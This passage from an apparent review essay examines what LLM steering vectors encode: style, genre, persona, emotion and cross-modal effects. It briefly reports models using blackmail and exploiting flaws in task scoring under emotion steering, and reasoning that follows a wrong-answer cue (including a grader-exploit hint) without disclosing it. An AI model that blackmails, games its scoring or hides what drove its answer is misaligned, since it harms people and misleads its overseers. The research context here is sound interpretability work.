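In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) steered Alpaca 7B, an early chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. They used restaurant reviews from Yelp, Reddit comments labeled with emotions, and lines from Shakespeare with modern translations. They computed a difference of means for each style and added it at layers 18 to 20.

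The researchers gave the model 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and 49 open prompts, such as "Describe a piece of artwork". The sentiment and emotion vectors changed the answers to the open prompts but hardly affected the factual ones. The vectors may encode tone and not facts, but it is also hard for a one-line answer to show much tone.

In longer answers, the content did change. With the Shakespeare vector, the model defined happiness in archaic English and added that "the soul duly commends itself to the Lord". The two sides of this dataset were translations of each other, so religious content should have mostly canceled out. Steering towards archaic English may have also produced religious content because the two often occur together in the texts that models learn from.

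The Yelp vectors often added food to the model's output. Asked about a typical family's day in 1980 and steered towards positive sentiment, the model described a delicious breakfast, a great lunch and a varied dinner. Both sides of the contrast were restaurant reviews, so food should have canceled here too. It would remain after the subtraction if happy customers wrote mostly about the food and unhappy ones about the service.

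In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a separate vector for each author. They paired each of the author's texts with a neutral answer from GPT-3.5 to the same request, such as the author's headline and GPT-3.5's headline for the same article. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat with these vectors and measured how closely its output matched what the author had written. The METEOR score, which measures word overlap, rose from 0.259 to 0.304 for tweets and from 0.161 to 0.180 for reviews, but only from 0.295 to 0.297 for scientific abstracts.

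Every pair contrasts a person's writing with GPT-3.5's, so every author's vector includes the difference between the two. Part of the gain could therefore come from a shift towards human writing in general. Steering with a different author's vector would show how much of the gain is specific to the author.

One author in the study wrote headlines about child safety. The tokens in these headlines that best matched the vector were the colon, "for", "What", "Need" and the end of "Tips". For an article on internet use, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The colon is a punctuation habit and tips for parents are a convention of advice columns, so the vector seems to contain both style and genre. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple subtraction may not fully separate style from content, and that a single vector may mix several aspects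 of style.

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* tries to separate seven aspects of style, namely tone, diction, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features. For each aspect, a language model rewrote the author's text with the opposite quality, such as literal instead of figurative language. GPT-4.1 then rated how much each of six aspects had changed in samples of 200 rewrites.

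| Aspect the rewrite should change | Share of rewrites in which it changed most |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% |
| Tone | 93.5% |
| Syntax | 87.0% |
| Perspective | 63.5% |
| Figurative language | 50.5% |
| Structure | 25.5% |

Reorganizing an argument usually changes its sentences and tone too, whereas a writer can replace a few words without changing anything else. In about three quarters of the rewrites meant to change structure, another aspect changed at least as much as structure, so "structure" is a poor label for the resulting vector.

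The vectors for the different aspects all pointed in similar directions, and the study interprets their shared part as the author's general style. However, the positive text is always the author's own, and a language model writes all the negative ones. Let e be the activation for the author's text, n_d the average for the rewrites of aspect d, and n̄ the average over all aspects. Then

e − n_d = (e − n̄) + (n̄ − n_d)

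The term e − n̄ is the same for every aspect. It includes any general difference between the author's writing and the model's, and the study notes that the model may have contributed to the shared part. The remainders n̄ − n_d add up to zero, so on average they must point away from one another. The study removed the shared direction slightly differently and found that 60% of the pairs of remainders pointed in opposing directions, which is partly a result of the arithmetic.

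Steering gives better evidence that the remainders matter. With the shared direction alone, a measure of similarity to the author's style was 0.267. Adding the combined remainders raised it to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153.

The full method also did better than Zhang and colleagues' single vector on Reddit posts. On a similar measure, it scored 0.676 against 0.552 with a Llama model and 0.678 against 0.655 with a Qwen model. The full method also chooses the steering strength separately for each text, which may explain part of the gain.

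### Which style preferences steer well

Some features of style are much easier to steer than others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tested 36 preferences in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after choosing the best of two layers and a suitable strength for each vector. The table lists the preferences that ranked among the ten best or ten worst in both models.

| Steered well | Steered poorly |
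|---|---|
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
| Step-by-step structure | Screenplay format |
| Formal tone | Tweet style |
| Informal tone | Question-and-answer format |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional sentences |
| Capitals for emphasis | Third-person perspective |

The study suggests that vectors work best for features that affect the whole text or that models already use often. Adding the same vector at every token suits a formal tone, which can influence almost any word. But a rhyme needs one particular word at the end of a line, and that word depends on an earlier line.

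The researchers made these vectors from answers to short general questions and then used them for summaries and emails. Many preferences became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. Some of these changes may be due to the different scoring models and scales used in the two settings. Summaries also leave little room for addressing the reader.

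Applying two vectors at once lowered the average score for the two preferences by a further 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors. The methods with the smallest drops usually produced less coherent text. With four vectors, the text from most methods showed little or no sign of the preferences.

### Genre

Jorgensen and colleagues used their centered averages to steer stories from one genre to another. They cut fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in half and had GPT-2 Small continue them for 80 tokens, adding a vector for a different genre at layer 3. They measured the effect using word stems that appeared at least twice in one genre's stories and never in the others'. Steering made the target genre's stems more frequent and the original genre's less frequent.

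The word-list scores show that the vocabulary changed, but not whether the plot did. A football match described as "magical" and "enchanted" would score as fantasy even if nothing supernatural happened. The word lists also came from the same collections of stories as the vectors, which favors a vector that encodes only those words.

In one example from Llama 2 7B, the fantasy vector changes the plot. A boy comes inside after kicking a football. Without steering, he tells his mother that he wants to be a professional player. With the vector, he tells her about a strange creature in the garden, which turns out to be a fairy. The sentences are equally plain in both versions, so the vector has added a stock fantasy subject without making the language more literary. One selected example can't show how often this happens.

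In GPT-2 XL, the logit lens linked the sports vector to "victorious", "triumph" and "cheering", but "ball", "team" and "stadium" were not among the top five tokens. The vector may encode the triumphant ending of a typical sports story, or just the story's excited mood.

Later work has added little direct evidence about plots. The preference study suggests that genre is harder to steer when it requires a particular layout, since screenplay format was among the hardest preferences to steer in both models. It remains unclear to what extent the events changed by the literary estrangement vectors were stock elements of uncanny fiction. The paraphrase test described earlier would help, because if readers can still guess the genre from plain summaries of the steered stories, steering has changed more than the vocabulary.

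### Persona and emotion vectors

Persona vectors are meant to capture character traits, such as sycophancy, rather than writing styles. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that Chen and colleagues' method for finding these vectors needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It also describes uses beyond steering, such as monitoring a model's traits, and later work that combined vectors for the two ends of each Big Five personality dimension.

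The method doesn't separate character from style, though. The preference study used the same procedure to make its vectors for bullet points and rhyme. A vector for "evil" could encode hostile vocabulary as well as harmful intentions, and either could raise the score that a language model gives the steered answers. Testing the vector on decisions where the answer can't include hostile language would help distinguish the two.

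Emotion vectors raise a similar question. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) objects that earlier studies of emotion in language models all used texts with explicit emotion words, so the models' activations may have reflected a word like "devastated" rather than the emotional meaning of the situation. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* uses input texts without emotion words, but it still has to guide the model towards a particular emotion, and that guidance could introduce another difference.

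In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a story-based design that Hollowell later copied. They measured how strongly the vectors were present when the model read about situations such as a child's first steps or an eviction notice. The activations tended to point towards the target emotion even though the prompts didn't name it.

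A stricter test changed only the number in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The emotion readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Since the wording stayed almost the same, neither emotional vocabulary nor register can explain this result, and the model has to recognize what the dose means.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect choices. They had the model choose between two activities at a time, from a list of 64, and computed a rating for each activity with the Elo system used in chess. They then added an emotion vector, scaled to half the length of a typical activation, only at the tokens naming half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity the model had chosen half the time against a given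 alternative would now be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

The model answers this test with a single letter, so a change in writing style can't produce the effect. The vectors might still encode only how good or bad an activity seems, without distinguishing bliss from pride, for example. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the emotion vectors differ mainly along two axes, one that is roughly pleasantness and one that is intensity. The choice test is therefore stronger evidence for an abstract direction of pleasantness than for 171 separate emotions.

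Two other results suggest that the vectors aren't limited to storytelling. *Functional Emotion Without Character* describes directions for the emotion of whoever is currently speaking, which overlap with the directions from third-person stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that steering changed how often the model used blackmail or exploited flaws in a task's scoring.

Even so, the same vector can encode both an abstract emotion and its typical words. The logit lens shows that the "desperate" vector makes "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, while the "calm" vector makes a common swear word less likely.

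### Steering images with text vectors, and the reverse

A vector that works on new prompts may still encode wording, because the old and new prompts share vocabulary, grammar and register. Images are a harder test because they have no sentence length and usually no words, so a vector that only changes wording should have little effect.

Zeng and colleagues also steered text with image vectors, in addition to steering images with text vectors. Their three models generate both text and images with the same weights. For the image pairs, they used an image-editing model to change each picture in two opposite ways, such as making a person happier and sadder. They averaged the activations over all the image tokens, took the difference between the two sets' means, and added it to the model's activations while it wrote text.

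A language model judged whether the steered output showed more of the intended quality than the unsteered output. The researchers repeated this at several strengths, plotted the success rate as a curve and compared the areas under the curves:

recovery = area for the vector from the other medium / area for the vector from the same medium

A value of 1 means that both vectors worked equally well. The table gives averages over the three models and three ranges of layers.

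| Concept | Text vector steering images | Image vector steering text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Color | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanliness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The values above 1 are probably due to weak image vectors in two of the models, which make the text vectors look better by comparison. The left–right vectors mostly failed even within one medium, so their failure has little to do with transfer. Size is a clearer failure of transfer, because its text vectors steered images but its image vectors had much less effect on text.

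Transfer from images to text is stronger evidence than transfer from text to images that the vectors encode more than particular words. The text vectors came from activations at words such as "happy" and "sad", and these models generate images from written descriptions, so a vector that encoded only the word "happy" could change an image much as adding that word to the description would. The image pairs contained no such words, yet the emotion vectors made from them steered text almost as well as the text vectors did.

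Transfer between media doesn't show exactly what the vector encodes. If the image editor makes happy scenes brighter as well as adding smiles, the vector may also encode brightness and make the text mention sunshine. Transfer also doesn't rule out that the vector encodes a genre.

Zeng and colleagues made a vector from purely linguistic pairs, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Moving along it changed the formality of people's clothes and the design of rooms in images. This contradicts the prediction that a surface-style vector would have little effect on what a picture shows. The model evidently connects formal language with other kinds of formality.

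A vector for English versus French had a similar effect, although its paired sentences had the same meaning. Steering towards French added mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and a vintage car to the pictures, made the people look more feminine, and turned writing in the pictures into French-looking nonsense. The pairs never mentioned these cultural associations. The formality and French results are selected examples from one model, so they show that such effects occur but not how common they are.

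The activations suggest how transfer can work. Text and images occupy separate regions, but some differences within each region point in similar directions. In the middle layers of UniAR, one of the three models, the average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. Yet the direction from sad to happy was similar in both media, with a cosine similarity of 0.47.

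Transfer didn't always require similar directions. In Emu3.5, text vectors steered images even though they were almost at right angles to the image vectors for every concept except color.

### One behavior, different cues

If a steering vector encodes an abstract behavior, vectors built from different examples of that behavior should be similar. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested this with models that reason in writing before they answer. They added a cue pointing to a wrong answer and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a piece of XML metadata, a hint about how to exploit the grader, or an unethical insider tip.

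For each cue, the researchers took the average activation for answers whose reasoning mentioned the cue and subtracted the average for answers whose reasoning did not. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for the professor, metadata and insider tip had cosine similarities with one another between 0.49 and 0.82. The vector for the grader hint pointed in a different direction from all three. In the two smaller models, the vectors were not consistently aligned.

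The choice of layer may explain some of this disagreement. The researchers took each vector from the layer where a probe worked best, which ranged from layer 7 to layer 41 in Gemma 3 12B. When they made vectors from template answers and compared them at one middle layer, the average similarity between cues was 0.88 in both Gemma models and 0.71 in Qwen3.5 9B. But template answers resemble one another in wording, which could produce some of this similarity.

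Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Gemma 3 12B. The size of the increase depended mainly on the questions and cue used in the test, regardless of which cue was used to make the vector. On MMLU questions where the cue was the professor's opinion, the share of responses that mentioned the cue rose from 62% to 89%. The model chose the suggested answer about as often as before, but the share of those responses that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

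Alignment between vectors was neither necessary nor sufficient for these effects. Vectors optimized directly for mentioning cues worked about as well as the difference-of-means vectors, although the cosine similarity between the two kinds was at most 0.04. In Gemma 3 4B, the template vectors were closely aligned, but steering had almost no effect.

These results make it unlikely that the successful vectors encode one particular cue. They could still encode a habit of repeating more of the prompt, which would also increase mentions of the cue. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, most of the extra mentions came in answers that hadn't followed the professor's suggestion. This is consistent with the vector making the model discuss the prompt more thoroughly, whether or not the cue had influenced the answer. The study also lists no experiments that steer with random vectors, so it is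 unclear how much of the effect depends on a specific direction.

### How the pairs decide the mixture

Zhang and colleagues showed that changing the pairs changes what a vector does. They had GPT rewrite the child-safety author's headlines with exclamation marks and recomputed the vector. The steered headline became "Tips for Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: A Must-Read for Parents!" When they instead removed colons and subheadings from the headlines, the model wrote "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". The punctuation changed with the pairs, but both headlines still offered tips, as advice columns often do, so that convention didn't depend on the colon.

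Each of the three readings therefore has some support, but for different vectors. Surface style is the simplest explanation for vectors that add bullet points, capitals or exclamation marks. Genre fits the fairy in the garden and the tips for parents, but it has the weakest evidence, mostly word counts and selected examples. The emotion vectors give the best evidence for abstract content, because they respond to the meaning of a dose and change choices that involve no prose.

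None of these abstract vectors concerns a mode of representation, since happiness is a property of a person or situation and mentioning a cue is a behavior. The emotion results make it more plausible that a direction for such a mode exists, but they can't replace a test of the estrangement vectors.

Two vectors with the same label can also encode different mixtures of style and content. Suppose one researcher makes an anger vector from calm and furious versions of the same complaint, and another makes one from calmly written stories about people who suffer an injustice or receive a kindness. The first vector should mainly change the narrator's tone, while the second should mainly change what happens in the text. In the earlier example of a family in the 1980s, the anger vector that Diallo and colleagues made from unmatched comments behaved more like the second.
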